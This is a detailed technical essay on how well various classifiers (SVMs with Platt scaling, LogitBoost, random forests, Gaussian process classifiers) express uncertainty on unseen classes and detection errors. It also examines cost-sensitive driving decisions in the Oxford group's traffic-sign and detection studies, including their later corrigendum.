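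Platt scaling adds a confidence to the SVM's label. It gives every input far from the training data nearly the same probability, 1/(1 + exp(A b + B)), where b is the SVM's bias and A and B are the parameters of the Platt curve. If b is −0.5, A is −5 and B is 0, the probability of a traffic light tends to 0.076, so the SVM labels any sufficiently strange object as background with 92% confidence. A GPC with the same kernel would tend to 0.5, whereas the SVM's limit depends on a bias and a curve fitted to the known classes.

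This may explain an odd result in the Oxford group's 2013 paper. On one unseen road sign, the RBF SVM's normalised entropy averaged 0.313 with a standard deviation of only 0.012, which means it gave one of the two known signs a probability of about 0.944 (± 0.003) each time. Its mean entropies on four of the five unseen signs lay between 0.306 and 0.335, as expected if all were near the same limit.

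Grimmett and colleagues instead argued that the spikes are narrow because the estimated class probabilities decay gradually through feature space far from the decision boundary, so the features of an unseen class cover only a small range of probabilities. The two accounts are compatible, but theirs does not explain why the scores change so slowly or what value they approach. The flattening of Platt's curve can't be the whole reason, since the curve is still fairly steep at 0.944. If the curve gave 0.995 at the edge of the margin, a spread of 0.003 in probability would require a spread of about 0.01 in the scores. The SVM must have given nearly identical scores to images that varied in lighting, size and angle.

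The GPC used the same type of kernel and had a mean entropy of about 0.50 on this sign, but a truly remote input should give 1. The limit explanation therefore works only if the SVM had a shorter length scale than the GPC. That is plausible, because cross-validation chose the SVM's length scale by how well it separated two signs that were easy to separate. Many settings would have scored almost equally well, leaving little basis for choosing among them. The explanation remains an inference because the group did not publish its values of b, A, B or the length scale.

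### Why LogitBoost is so confident

LogitBoost builds its score one small decision tree at a time, weighting the training examples according to how the earlier trees performed on them. The Oxford group used 500 trees. The probability is

p = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(−f))

which is Platt's curve with A fixed at −2 and B at 0. Nothing adjusts the curve to held-out data.

Training maximises the likelihood of the training labels. Once every training example has a score on the correct side of zero, doubling all the scores always increases the likelihood, so further trees tend to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Only the learning rate and the number of trees limit this. If each of 500 trees adds just 0.01 in the same direction, the score is 5 and the probability 0.99995.

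In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) measured how badly boosting estimates probabilities on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, medical data and particle physics. They boosted either full decision trees or stumps, which are trees with a single split. The table shows the average cross-entropy on test data, a penalty that rises steeply when a classifier gives the true label a low probability.

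| Trees | No correction | Fixed curve | Training to maximise likelihood | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.607 | 0.469 | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| Full trees | 0.484 | 0.560 | 0.499 | 0.380 |

The uncorrected outputs of AdaBoost, an older boosting algorithm, cluster near the middle of the scale, which is the opposite of LogitBoost's fault. For stumps, the fixed curve corrected this almost as well as a fitted one. For full trees, which could separate the training data completely, the fixed curve was worse than no correction. Training to maximise likelihood, as LogitBoost does, did little better. Grimmett and colleagues chose the depth of their trees by cross-validation, but their two signs were so distinct that even shallow trees could probably separate the training data.

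The trees also don't lower confidence on strange inputs. Each tree compares features with thresholds, and a feature's exact value stops mattering once it passes the outermost threshold. Every window, however unusual, ends up in a leaf of each tree, and the leaf values come from the training data. On the same unseen sign, LogitBoost's mean entropy was 0.015, so it gave one of the two wrong signs a probability of about 0.9986. The Oxford group's explanation fits LogitBoost better than the SVM, because Platt's curve is nearly flat at this point, where raising the score by half a unit changes the probability by only 0.001. A later algorithm, Confidence Boosting, changed the training to address this overconfidence.

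### Random forests and the cost of dissent

A random forest also consists of decision trees, but it trains them independently. Each tree gets a random sample of the training examples and a limited random choice of features, about 14 of the 200 in the traffic-light work. The trees then vote, and the share of votes for a class is its probability. If 450 of 500 trees vote for "traffic light", the probability of that class is 0.9.

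Grimmett and colleagues compared a random forest to drawing 500 boundaries from the range of plausible ones and averaging their answers, and for this reason expected forests to be more introspective than SVMs or LogitBoost. The averaging is cruder than a GPC's because every tree has an equal vote. They pointed out that training does some weighting in advance, since it builds only trees that separate their own sample of the data.

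Equal votes tend to make the forest underconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, traced this to the fact that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a window is plainly background, but the random sampling leads 10% of the trees to vote for a light. The forest's probability is then 0.1, though it should be close to zero. No tree can vote below zero to compensate, so errors near either end of the scale can only move the average towards the middle. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the effect strongest in random forests, whose trees vary more because each works with restricted features. The forests were well calibrated on some of the eight problems and poorly calibrated on others. Bagged trees, which also vote but can use all the features, were well calibrated on most.

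The disagreement among the trees comes from random sampling, and nothing makes it grow with distance from the data. Beyond its outermost thresholds, each tree gives a constant answer, as in LogitBoost. If all 500 trees agree in an outlying region, the forest will be certain there, however far the region is from the data. A forest may well be uncertain about an unseen class, but this is partly because it is often uncertain about familiar classes too.

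### Adding uncertainty to the margin

Some researchers kept the SVM but tried to take account of the version space, which is the set of all boundaries consistent with the training labels. Suppose there is only one feature, all background examples have values of 0 or less, and all lights have values of 2 or more. Any threshold between 0 and 2 separates them, and an SVM picks 1, the middle of the gap. Three quarters of the possible thresholds would label a new window with a value of 1.5 as a light. Here the distance from the SVM's boundary is a good substitute for disagreement in the version space. With two or more features, the possible boundaries can also tilt, so they spread farther apart to the sides of the data, and the SVM's score doesn't reflect this.

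*Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification* (Tong and Koller, 2001) used the version space to justify its method of choosing which texts a human should label next. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval* (Tong and Chang) applied the idea to image searches in which the user marks pictures as relevant or not. In both cases the version space guides the collection of labels, but the classifier still predicts from one boundary.

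In *Power SVM*, Zhang, Yu and Teng (2012) changed the margin itself by giving each training example an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. An example could fall short of the edge of the margin by u without penalty. An ordinary SVM is the case where every u is zero. To find u for a positive example, they trained a small SVM to separate that example from all the negatives. If this small SVM also separated the rest of the positive class from the negatives well, the example was distinctive and got a low u, so the final boundary had to stay further from it.

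The method improved accuracy when training data were scarce. With 200 handwritten digits for training, it beat an ordinary SVM on all ten digits, by 1.2 to 12.4 percentage points. The uncertainties seem to have mattered, because in telling indoor from outdoor scenes, random values of u reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 75.2%, while the calculated values raised it to 81.9%. But the uncertainties describe only the training examples. A new input still gets a single score from a single boundary, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether that score better predicted the classifier's errors. Grimmett and colleagues cited the work as sharing their intuition that a classifier should account for variation among plausible models, which is a weaker claim than saying the method makes an SVM introspective.

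Researchers in open-set recognition, where some test inputs belong to no known class, dealt more directly with the space far from the data. Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe several of their designs. The 1-vs-Set Machine adds a second plane to a linear SVM, behind the positive class, so that the SVM no longer accepts points arbitrarily far beyond that class. The slab between the planes still extends sideways without limit. The Weibull-calibrated SVM adds a model of each known class whose probability falls with distance from the training examples. Mendes Júnior and colleagues' own method trains one RBF SVM per class, each with a negative bias. All of these SVMs classify a remote input as negative, so the system labels it "unknown".

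A negative bias would not help the traffic-light detector in the same way, because the detector has only one object class. A negative answer means "background", and the car keeps driving.

### Can calibration after training repair the probabilities?

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 study supports a rival view that an engineer can train almost any accurate classifier and correct its probabilities afterwards. They compared ten learning methods on the same eight problems, training each on 4,000 cases and calibrating it on another 1,000. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before calibration, while boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best ones afterwards. Calibration greatly improved the probabilities from SVMs and boosting but slightly worsened those from neural networks, which were already well calibrated.

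They tested two corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling works best when the distortion is S-shaped, as it was for SVMs and boosted trees. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more data. Platt scaling did better with fewer than a few hundred calibration cases, and isotonic regression did at least as well once there were 1,000. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, found that a different family of curves beat the S-shaped one for AdaBoost and for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent.

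Calibration on held-out data gives strong evidence about how reliable a classifier's confidence is on inputs like those in the calibration set. If a car drives the same streets in the same conditions, an engineer can collect held-out images there and check the calibration. Model averaging provides no such check on its own, since a Gaussian process classifier's probabilities depend on its prior and kernel.

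Calibration does not guarantee accurate probabilities for inputs unlike the calibration data, because it uses only the classifier's score. Suppose 990 of 1,000 calibration windows with a score of about 3 contain traffic lights, so the calibrated probability at that score is 0.99. The car then enters a district with illuminated shop signs, which were absent from the calibration data and also score about 3. If the signs are as common as the windows that scored 3 before, only about half of the detections at 0.99 will be correct. A better calibration curve cannot fix this, because any curve gives the same probability to two inputs with the same score. The classifier has reduced 200 features to one number and lost whatever made the signs unusual. A GPC's latent variance could still show that the signs are unfamiliar, but only if they are far from its training data.

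Very small probabilities are unreliable even on familiar streets. With 500 background windows for calibration, the lowest target probability in Platt's method is about 0.002, so any smaller probability is an extrapolation that the data cannot check. A fault in the calibration of the Oxford SVMs affected probabilities in this range, so the group later had to revise its results on decisions.

In their journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues objected that the 2005 study does not examine decisions made with the probabilities. They also objected that it attributes poor probabilities to the pursuit of a wide margin, whereas they blamed the treatment of distance and of alternative models. But their own comparison didn't quite test the rival view, because they calibrated the SVMs on held-out data while leaving LogitBoost with its fixed curve and the random forest with its raw votes. Niculescu-Mizil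 and Caruana had found that both kinds of classifier benefit from calibration, so a standard correction might have removed some of LogitBoost's extreme confidence. However, that correction would depend on how often LogitBoost misclassified the two signs it was trained on. It almost never did, so its confidence on unseen signs might have stayed nearly as high.

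## Which classifiers showed doubt on unseen classes and on their own mistakes?

The Oxford group tested the classifiers in two ways. In the unseen-class tests, the group trained a classifier on two classes and then gave it examples of a third. Any label it gave was wrong, so it should have been uncertain. In the detection tests, the classifier looked for one kind of object against a varied background, and the group checked whether it was more uncertain when it was wrong than when it was right. The GPCs did better than the SVMs and LogitBoost in both, but the size of their lead depended heavily on the setup, and part of it may come from how the group compared uncertainty between classifiers.

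### Laser scans from a robot car

In 2012, a year before the traffic-light paper, Paul and colleagues drove a robotic car carrying three laser scanners on a rotating mount around a science park in Oxfordshire at about 15 km/h. They split the scans into surface segments and labelled 1,497 of them by hand as building, tree, ground, hedge, car or background.

They compared a GPC with an SVM on all six classes, both with a squared exponential kernel, and scored them by F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. With half the segments held out for testing, the two classifiers scored the same on buildings, trees and hedges, and within 0.02 of each other on ground and cars. The SVM was better only on the mixed background class, with 0.82 against 0.75. The GPC used 300 training points in its predictions, while the SVM kept 411 support vectors.

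In the unseen-class test, both classifiers were trained only on buildings and ground, then given segments from the other four classes. The SVM assigned most of these segments to one of its two classes with high certainty. The GPC was less certain about most of them, with higher normalised entropy. Other choices of training classes gave the same pattern.

Paul and colleagues published this result as two histograms, without average entropies. Trees made up about 63% of the segments in the four unseen classes, so the histograms mostly show how the classifiers treated trees. The histograms also leave out new segments of building and ground, so a GPC that was uncertain about everything would have produced a similar result.

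The six-class results suggest that the GPC's uncertainty helped to pick out its errors, although less well for the rarer classes. When Paul and colleagues accepted only labels below a strict entropy threshold, the GPC had perfect precision on ground and still found 93% of the ground segments. For hedges, perfect precision reduced recall to 54%. At 90% precision, the GPC found 60% of the cars when trained on half the data, but only 27% when trained on a fifth. Paul and colleagues did not plot these precision-recall curves for the SVM, which might have done equally well.

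### Road signs outside the training set

The road-sign test used images from a German benchmark of more than 50,000 cropped photographs. Grimmett and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish "stop" from "lorries prohibited", a pair they chose arbitrarily. On 200 held-out images of each sign, the five classifiers in the 2013 paper had F1 scores between 0.982 and 0.997. In the journal paper, all seven classifiers got every image right. Precision and recall were therefore almost no help in choosing between the classifiers.

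The group then showed the classifiers five other signs: roadworks ahead, keep left, right ahead, yield and the 70 km/h speed limit. They repeated the experiment ten times for the 2013 paper and forty times for the journal paper, each time with a new random set of templates and a new sample of images. The table gives the lowest and highest mean normalised entropy among the five signs, then the average over all five.

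| Classifier | 2013 range | 2013 average | 2016 range | 2016 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC, squared exponential | 0.259–0.804 | 0.555 | 0.546–0.934 | 0.717 |
| GPC, linear | 0.155–0.811 | 0.435 | 0.569–0.925 | 0.726 |
| IVM | not tested | not tested | 0.539–0.931 | 0.724 |
| SVM, RBF | 0.255–0.335 | 0.304 | 0.407–0.641 | 0.510 |
| SVM, linear | 0.043–0.642 | 0.300 | 0.177–0.705 | 0.471 |
| LogitBoost | 0.007–0.021 | 0.014 | 0.008–0.059 | 0.023 |
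| Random forest | not tested | not tested | 0.394–0.904 | 0.692 |

An entropy of 0.02 means that the classifier gave one of the two wrong signs a probability of about 0.998. At 0.3 the probability is 0.95, and at 0.5 it is 0.89. LogitBoost was therefore almost certain of a wrong answer nearly every time. The GPCs were much less confident, but an entropy of 0.72, which was typical of them in 2016, still means that they gave a wrong sign a probability of 0.80.

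When the GPC and SVM used the same type of kernel, the GPC had the higher mean entropy on every sign in both studies, a total of twenty comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.47 down to 0.004, so the squared exponential GPC had practically no advantage on one sign in the 2013 study.

The values themselves varied much more between the two studies. The RBF SVM's mean entropy rose from 0.30 in 2013 to 0.51 in 2016, a change about as large as the gap between it and the corresponding GPC in either year. The SVM in 2016 was nearly as uncertain as the GPC had been in 2013, so a mean entropy of about 0.5 is not enough to identify which of the two classifiers produced it.

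The most obvious change in the setup is that the 2013 classifiers were trained on 800 images and the later ones on 400. Halving the data should make a GPC less certain, because fewer observations leave more latent variance. An SVM has no latent variance, so its rise in entropy needs another explanation. Grimmett and colleagues had also moved from five-fold to ten-fold cross-validation, which may have selected a different length scale. That would have changed the SVM's scores and, with them, the Platt curve. The group did not vary these settings one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The comparison does show that the RBF SVM's entropy of 0.3 on unseen signs was the result of one experiment and does not hold for SVMs in general.

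The error margins in the 2013 paper reflect little of this. The standard errors for its mean entropies are all below 0.003, but they cover only repeated runs of a single setup. Those runs also had training images in common. The benchmark had 420 images of the "lorries prohibited" sign, so if each run trained on 400 of them, any two runs shared at least 380.

The journal paper probably reports standard deviations as standard errors. It gives a standard error of 0.239 for the linear SVM's mean entropy on one sign. Over forty runs, that would imply a standard deviation between runs of 0.239 × √40, or about 1.5, which is impossible for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If the figures are in fact standard deviations, the true standard errors for the squared exponential GPC and the RBF SVM are mostly around 0.02. The smallest gap between those two classifiers in 2016 was 0.09, which would be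 hard to attribute to chance.

### What a mean entropy can hide

A high mean entropy on unseen signs shows that a classifier was uncertain about them. Whether it could also distinguish them from the training signs depends on its entropies for those signs. Grimmett and colleagues reported that all seven classifiers were confident about the two training signs, which counts in favour of the GPCs and, in this test, the random forest. But they showed this only in histograms, and their table covers only the unseen signs.

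The missing entropy values for the training signs matter most for LogitBoost. Suppose its entropy was usually around 0.001 on those signs and 0.02 on the new ones. A threshold of 0.005 would then flag most of the new signs, even though 0.02 looks far too confident. LogitBoost would still be dangerous in a robot that took its probabilities literally, but it could be useful in one that only needed to know which images to pass to a human. Without the values for the training signs, nobody can rule this out. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023), which later ran the same kind of test on digits, reports mean entropy for both the digits used in training and a digit left out.

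The mean can also hide a dangerous minority of confident errors. A classifier with an entropy of 0.5 on every unseen image has the same mean as one with 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest, but the second is certain of a wrong answer half the time. The linear SVM was somewhat uneven in this way. On one sign in 2013, its mean entropy was 0.642, about twice the RBF SVM's, but its standard deviation was 0.294. On the same sign, the linear GPC had a mean of 0.811 and a standard deviation of 0.184, which leaves far less room for confident errors. This is why the group described the linear SVM's uncertainty as inconsistent, even though its average was sometimes fairly high.

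The result also depends on which class is unseen. The classifiers were least uncertain about the 70 km/h sign, which looks like one of the signs they had learned. Confusing similar signs is presumably the mistake a sign reader is most likely to make on the road, where it would meet many round signs with red borders. A high average uncertainty over five unseen classes may therefore overstate how well the car is protected when it needs to be. For example, the random forest's mean entropy was 0.904 on one sign but 0.394 on another, slightly below the RBF SVM's 0.407 on that second sign.

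### Detecting lights, pedestrians and cars

The detection tests formally have no unseen classes, because the background class is supposed to cover everything except the object. In practice, many test windows will differ in some way from the detector's training data.

The journal paper used three public data sets. The Paris traffic-light video has 11,178 frames. Grimmett and colleagues split them so that no physical light appeared in both the training and test data, and left out yellow lights, partly hidden lights and any that the data set's makers had marked as ambiguous. The Daimler set contains grey-scale images of pedestrians, and the KITTI set has street scenes with cars, filmed from a car in a German city. For pedestrians and cars, the group replaced the templates with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strongly edges run in each direction in each small cell of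 the image. HOG features suit objects that vary more in appearance than traffic lights.

| | Paris traffic lights | Daimler pedestrians | KITTI cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training windows (object / background) | 250 / 500 | 250 / 500 | 200 / 500 |
| Test windows (object / background) | 1,000 / 2,500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 2,000 / 5,000 |
| F1: IVM | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| F1: GPC, squared exponential | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
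| F1: GPC, linear | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| F1: SVM, RBF | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
| F1: SVM, linear | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
| F1: LogitBoost | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| F1: Random forest | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

The GPCs and SVMs are almost equally accurate on each data set, so differences in their uncertainty are unlikely to reflect differences in accuracy. LogitBoost is slightly less accurate on the harder sets, and the random forest is much less accurate. On the Daimler set, the forest missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 pedestrians, while the IVM missed about 1,000. The forest's precision was 0.984, the highest of the seven classifiers, so it reported a pedestrian only on strong evidence. It would presumably have found many more with a threshold below 0.5.

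To compare the detectors' uncertainty, the group sorted each one's decisions into objects found, background correctly dismissed, false alarms and missed objects. For each category, they drew a cumulative curve showing how many decisions had a given normalised entropy or less. A good detector makes most of its correct decisions with little uncertainty, so the curves for those decisions rise steeply on the left. Its curves for errors stay near zero until the far right, where entropy is highest.

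A robot can also use a point on the horizontal axis as a threshold, accepting every decision with entropy below it and deferring the rest. Suppose a cautious detector and a bold one each classify 940 of 1,000 windows correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the robot accepts 800 correct decisions and 5 errors from the cautious detector, and 900 correct decisions and 30 errors from the bold one. With the cautious detector, it accepts a sixth as many errors but defers 195 windows, 140 of which were classified correctly.

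In both papers, the GPCs were the more cautious classifiers. Grimmett and colleagues found in 2013 that the SVMs and LogitBoost made significant numbers of mistakes at fairly low entropies, whereas the GPCs reached similar numbers only at higher entropies. The GPCs were also less certain about many of their correct decisions, which the group described as the trade-off for a more realistic assessment. The journal paper found the same pattern on all three data sets, and the GPC variants had very similar curves for lights and pedestrians. The corrigendum added simulated ideal classifiers for comparison, and the GPCs were the closest to the better one.

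How much deferring decisions hurts depends on what happens to the deferred windows. Grimmett and colleagues pointed out that a deferred decision is not a wrong one. A car can easily take a second image, but if that image is the next frame of a video, it will probably look nearly the same and leave the detector just as uncertain. Asking a human is more likely to resolve the uncertainty, but it is much too slow for a car approaching a junction.

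The group mainly compared classifiers at similar entropies, which favours any classifier that is less confident overall. Suppose the bold detector accepts 800 correct decisions and 5 errors when its threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.2. At that setting, it separates its errors from its correct answers as well as the cautious detector does, and its entropies are just lower. A fairer test would fix the number of correct decisions each detector accepts and compare the errors. Readers can do this with the published curves by finding the threshold on one plot and the errors on another.

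The GPCs' cautious probabilities can still be useful despite this objection, because a robot that weighs probabilities against the consequences of its decisions uses the values directly, without choosing a new threshold for each classifier. The group later tested this use. But the curves are weaker evidence than they first appear that a GPC's uncertainty identifies its wrong answers.

### Doubting everything

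The random forest was biased towards low confidence, and its probabilities were rarely far from 0.5. It was therefore highly uncertain about its correct decisions as well as its errors on all three data sets.

Grimmett and colleagues also plotted the errors alone. They sampled 1,000 objects and 1,000 background windows from each data set and measured the share of a detector's errors whose probabilities fell within a given distance of 0.5. The forest came very close to the ideal curve on every data set, as did the IVM on the cars. The group took this as a strong indication of introspective power, but noted that the confidence of correct decisions also matters. For the forest it matters more than the errors do, because a detector whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0.5 must have nearly all its errors there too.

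Exactly a third of the windows in the Daimler test contained a pedestrian. As an extreme example, a detector that gave every window a probability of one third would be calibrated, and each of its errors would have a normalised entropy of 0.92. It would miss every pedestrian, but judged by its errors alone, it would look like one of the most introspective detectors in the study.

The forest's doubt may reflect its settings as much as the general behavior of random forests. Averaging the votes of noisy trees pulls probabilities away from 0 and 1, but usually less far than this. In the demonstration that accompanies *Probability calibration*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, a forest's probabilities cluster around 0.2 and 0.9. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) found in *Random Forest Calibration* that tree depth matters a great deal. On artificial data with two features, a maximum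 depth of four splits gave better calibrated probabilities than two or eight. Across 30 real data sets, a forest with tuned settings often matched or beat forests corrected by the best calibration methods.

The Oxford group chose the main settings of the SVMs and LogitBoost by cross-validation, but set the forest's number of trees and features in advance, following common advice, and described no tuning of its depth. A tuned forest might have been more confident when it was right, but these experiments don't show whether it would have stayed uncertain when it was wrong.

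### Few images and hand-made features

The detectors in the 2013 paper trained on 1,000 windows, and those in the journal paper on 700 or 750. Grimmett and colleagues kept the later sets small partly to expose rare, confident errors, which larger training sets make less common but, they argued, never eliminate. Using small training sets is a reasonable way to study such errors in a test of a few thousand windows. The sets were also small enough for a full GPC.

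The Daimler set alone has about 84,000 images, and the detectors trained on less than 1% of them. An SVM or LogitBoost could have used many more, so the practical choice was between a GPC trained on a few hundred images and one of these classifiers trained on tens of thousands. The group did not run that comparison. The extra data would probably have removed many of the SVM's or LogitBoost's errors. It is much less clear whether it would also have made them less confident in their remaining errors, since each still predicts from one fitted function.

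Engineers supplied the features in every test, and no classifier could detect a difference that those features didn't capture. In 2016, the squared exponential GPC's mean entropy on one sign varied by about 0.14 between runs. The random choice of templates may account for some of the variation between runs that year.

Better features already existed for road signs. In the official results of GTSRB, the benchmark that supplied the images, a committee of convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from pixels, reached 99.46% accuracy. Human performance was 98.84%, a random forest reached 96.14%, and the best of three simple linear classifiers with HOG features reached 95.68%. These figures cannot be compared with the Oxford scores, because classifying the benchmark's full range of signs is far harder than separating two of them. Still, they gave a robot builder in 2016 good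 reason to prefer learned features, which none of the classifiers in the Oxford tests used. In the corrigendum, the group left deep networks to future work.

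## Did better introspection lead to better decisions?

A robot can weigh each probability against how bad a mistake would be and take the action with the lower expected loss, instead of applying an entropy threshold. The Oxford group tested its seven classifiers this way in the journal paper and concluded that model averaging led to better decisions. The group later found a fault in the SVMs' probabilities, corrected it, and no longer saw a consistent difference.

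### From a probability to an action

In the group's scenario, the road ahead either has an object in it or is clear, and the car can either stop or go. Correct choices cost nothing. A needless stop costs 1, and driving on when there is an object costs r, the cost ratio. If the detector gives an object the probability p, the expected costs are

stop: 1 × (1 − p)

go: r × p

Stopping is cheaper when 1 − p is less than r × p, so the car should stop whenever

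p > 1 / (1 + r)

With a cost ratio of 3, the car stops when the probability is above 0.25, and with a ratio of a million, it stops when the probability is above about one in a million. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

Grimmett and colleagues argued that engineers should set the costs and derive the probability threshold from them, because costs are usually easier to quantify. They also noted that the costs reverse for driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, where a needless emergency stop is worse than a missed chance to brake. Their experiments covered only cost ratios of 1 or more, so they never tested a case where false alarms were the worse error.

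Introspection ought to help under this rule. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.3. The car drives on at a ratio of 1 but stops at a ratio of 3, avoiding the miss. If most of a detector's misses have probabilities near 0.5, a small increase in the ratio therefore removes most of them but causes some needless stops. If the detector had given the same pedestrian a probability of 0.001, the car would stop only if the ratio exceeded 999.

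| Cost ratio | Stop above this probability | Normalised entropy at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 399 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | about 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

Above a ratio of about 100, the decision depends on differences in probability that barely affect entropy. A classifier could therefore do well in the group's entropy tests and still make poor decisions at high ratios.

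### Raising the cost of a miss to ten million

Grimmett and colleagues tested the detectors for Paris traffic lights, Daimler pedestrians and KITTI cars by raising the cost of a missed object from 1 to 10 million while keeping the cost of a false alarm at 1. At each cost ratio, they counted the correct decisions and added up the total cost over the test set. The number of correct decisions falls as the ratio rises, because the car stops for more and more clear windows. They treated the speed of that fall as a question of usefulness and judged decision quality by total cost.

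At a ratio of 1, the total cost is the number of errors, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall. On KITTI, the IVM made about 770 errors, the squared exponential GPC 780 and the RBF SVM 800. The linear GPC and linear SVM both made about 900 to 910, LogitBoost 925 and the random forest 1,030. The choice of kernel mattered more than model averaging at this ratio, so any large benefit from averaging had to come at higher ratios.

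In the original results, better introspection seemed to lead to better decisions. The SVMs' costs rose steeply, which the group attributed to confident misses. The journal paper opened with a count of catastrophic decisions. Four of the seven classifiers made none, and the other three made 10, 17 and 44. The group concluded that model-averaging classifiers make better decisions than single-boundary ones, and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents even when their F1 scores looked worse.

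### A gap in the SVMs' probabilities

The original plots were also odd in that the SVMs' number of correct decisions hardly changed over a wide range of cost ratios. In the corrigendum, the group explained that its SVMs never gave a probability between 0.0025 and some value below one in a million. Some probabilities that should have been in this gap were below it.

The gap begins to matter at a ratio of 399, where the stopping threshold is 0.0025. As the ratio rises to about a million, the threshold moves through a range in which the SVM assigns no probabilities, so its decisions stay the same while the penalty for each miss keeps rising. Suppose a car should have had a probability of 0.002, which would make the robot stop for it once the ratio reached 499. If the fault lowers that probability to one in two million, the robot keeps driving until the ratio reaches two million. At a ratio of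 100,000, this car adds 100,000 to the total penalty when it should add nothing.

An entropy plot would hardly reveal the fault, because a probability of 0.0025 already has a normalised entropy of only 0.03. The group could therefore also keep its entropy results.

The group blamed "particular choices of optimisation bounds" without naming the bounds. These probably come from LIBSVM, the free software library the group used for its SVMs. In Debian's copy of the library's source code, *svm.cpp*, the output of Platt's curve passes through an iterative routine meant for problems with many classes. The routine stops once an error measure falls below 0.005 divided by the number of classes, or 0.0025 for two classes. If the curve gives the first class a probability of 0.003, the routine returns about 0.003, but if the curve gives 0.002, the routine stops one step too early and returns about 0.000012.

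The upper end of this gap matches the corrigendum exactly. The lower end does not, because this arithmetic puts it at about 0.00002, well above one in a million. The routine is therefore a probable but not certain cause. A change log hosted by Fedora shows that LIBSVM's developers removed this step for two-class problems in version 3.22, in December 2016, six months after the journal paper appeared. Other users of earlier versions could have had the same gap without noticing, since it affects only decisions that depend on very small probabilities.

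### The revised results

After removing the gap, Grimmett and colleagues replotted the results as averages over ten runs. The SVMs' most confident decisions improved, especially with the RBF kernel. But on traffic lights, the linear SVM still had higher costs than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic than before. On cars, the linear SVM did as badly as in the original paper, and the additional runs revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear GPC.

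The group concluded that no real classifier in the study could consistently avoid catastrophic outcomes on all three data sets, and that differences in introspection did not seem to have a tangible effect on decisions. It still considered introspection crucial to decision making, and it judged the GPCs slightly more introspective than the SVMs. It said that the calibration method and the choice of kernel, which the experiment had not controlled, might have influenced the results.

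This verdict may be slightly harsher than the results justify. The group reported that the GPC-based classifiers made poor high-confidence decisions only on KITTI, whereas the linear SVM incurred high losses on all three datasets. But the linear GPC failed badly even though it averages over models, so averaging alone does not prevent catastrophic errors. This failure is not very surprising, because a GPC with a linear kernel can become extremely confident far from its training data.

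The random forest did avoid high-cost errors, but the group gave it little credit because the forest was uncertain about everything. The number of trees also made its decisions at high ratios very simple. With 500 trees, the smallest probability above zero is 1/500, or 0.002. At any ratio above 499, whether 1,000 or 10 million, the car therefore stops if even one tree votes for an object and otherwise goes. This rule is cautious, but the car will miss any real object that gets no votes, however high the ratio.

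Not every record of Grimmett and colleagues' paper includes the correction. Oxford Robotics Institute's *MRG Publications* lists a corrigendum, but the abstract in the Technical University of Munich's publication record still has the original claim that better introspection improves decisions.

### Two simulated classifiers

To show what introspection could achieve, the group simulated the "uniform" and "optimal" classifiers, which are both wrong 25% of the time. For each, it drew scores for 2,000 objects and 5,000 background windows, as in the KITTI test, and repeated this ten times. The uniform classifier made catastrophic mistakes much like those of the real classifiers. The optimal classifier's total cost was lower or equal at every ratio.

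Suppose the uniform classifier's scores cover the whole scale evenly. A quarter of the objects then score below 0.5, with scores extending down to zero. At a ratio of 10,000 the threshold is about 0.0001, and an average of 0.1 objects out of 2,000 falls below it in each run. About nine runs in ten therefore have no miss, while about one in ten has a miss with a penalty of 10,000.

Suppose the optimal classifier guesses at random when its score is between 0.25 and 0.75, which happens half the time, and is always right otherwise. Above a ratio of 3, it misses nothing. But background windows also have scores above zero, so as the threshold falls, the car stops for nearly all of them. The classifier's cost therefore approaches 5,000, or one per background window. The corrigendum reports the same levelling off. A car that never moved would have the same cost, so the optimal classifier has no practical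 use at extreme ratios.

Calibration would fix that. In this example, every window that scores below 0.25 is background, so a calibrated classifier would give them all a probability of zero. The car could then drive past these 2,500 windows, and its cost would halve to 2,500. Calibration could not do the same for the uniform classifier, because a sizeable share of its answers are wrong at any score. At high ratios, the car would have to stop every time. The simulation supports the group's view that it matters where a classifier makes its errors, but a robot benefits fully only if the probabilities are also accurate.

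The group also used the two simulated classifiers as baselines for its error-window curves, which plot how close each detector's errors are to 0.5. In the example above, the uniform classifier's curve is a straight line, with half its errors within 0.25 of 0.5, while the optimal classifier has all its errors within that distance. On all three data sets, the GPCs' and the random forest's errors were closer to 0.5 than those of the SVMs and LogitBoost. The single-boundary classifiers were overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier.

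The advantage of model averaging is much clearer in these curves than in the decisions, because the curves hardly reflect extreme probabilities. A window extending 0.49 either side of 0.5 covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, so all cost ratios above 99 depend on the last 2% of the horizontal axis. For example, if a detector misses 200 cars, giving 199 of them probabilities above 0.3 and the last one 0.00001, its curve for missed cars reaches 99.5% at a distance of 0.2 and looks almost perfect. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the last car alone still adds 10,000 to the total cost.

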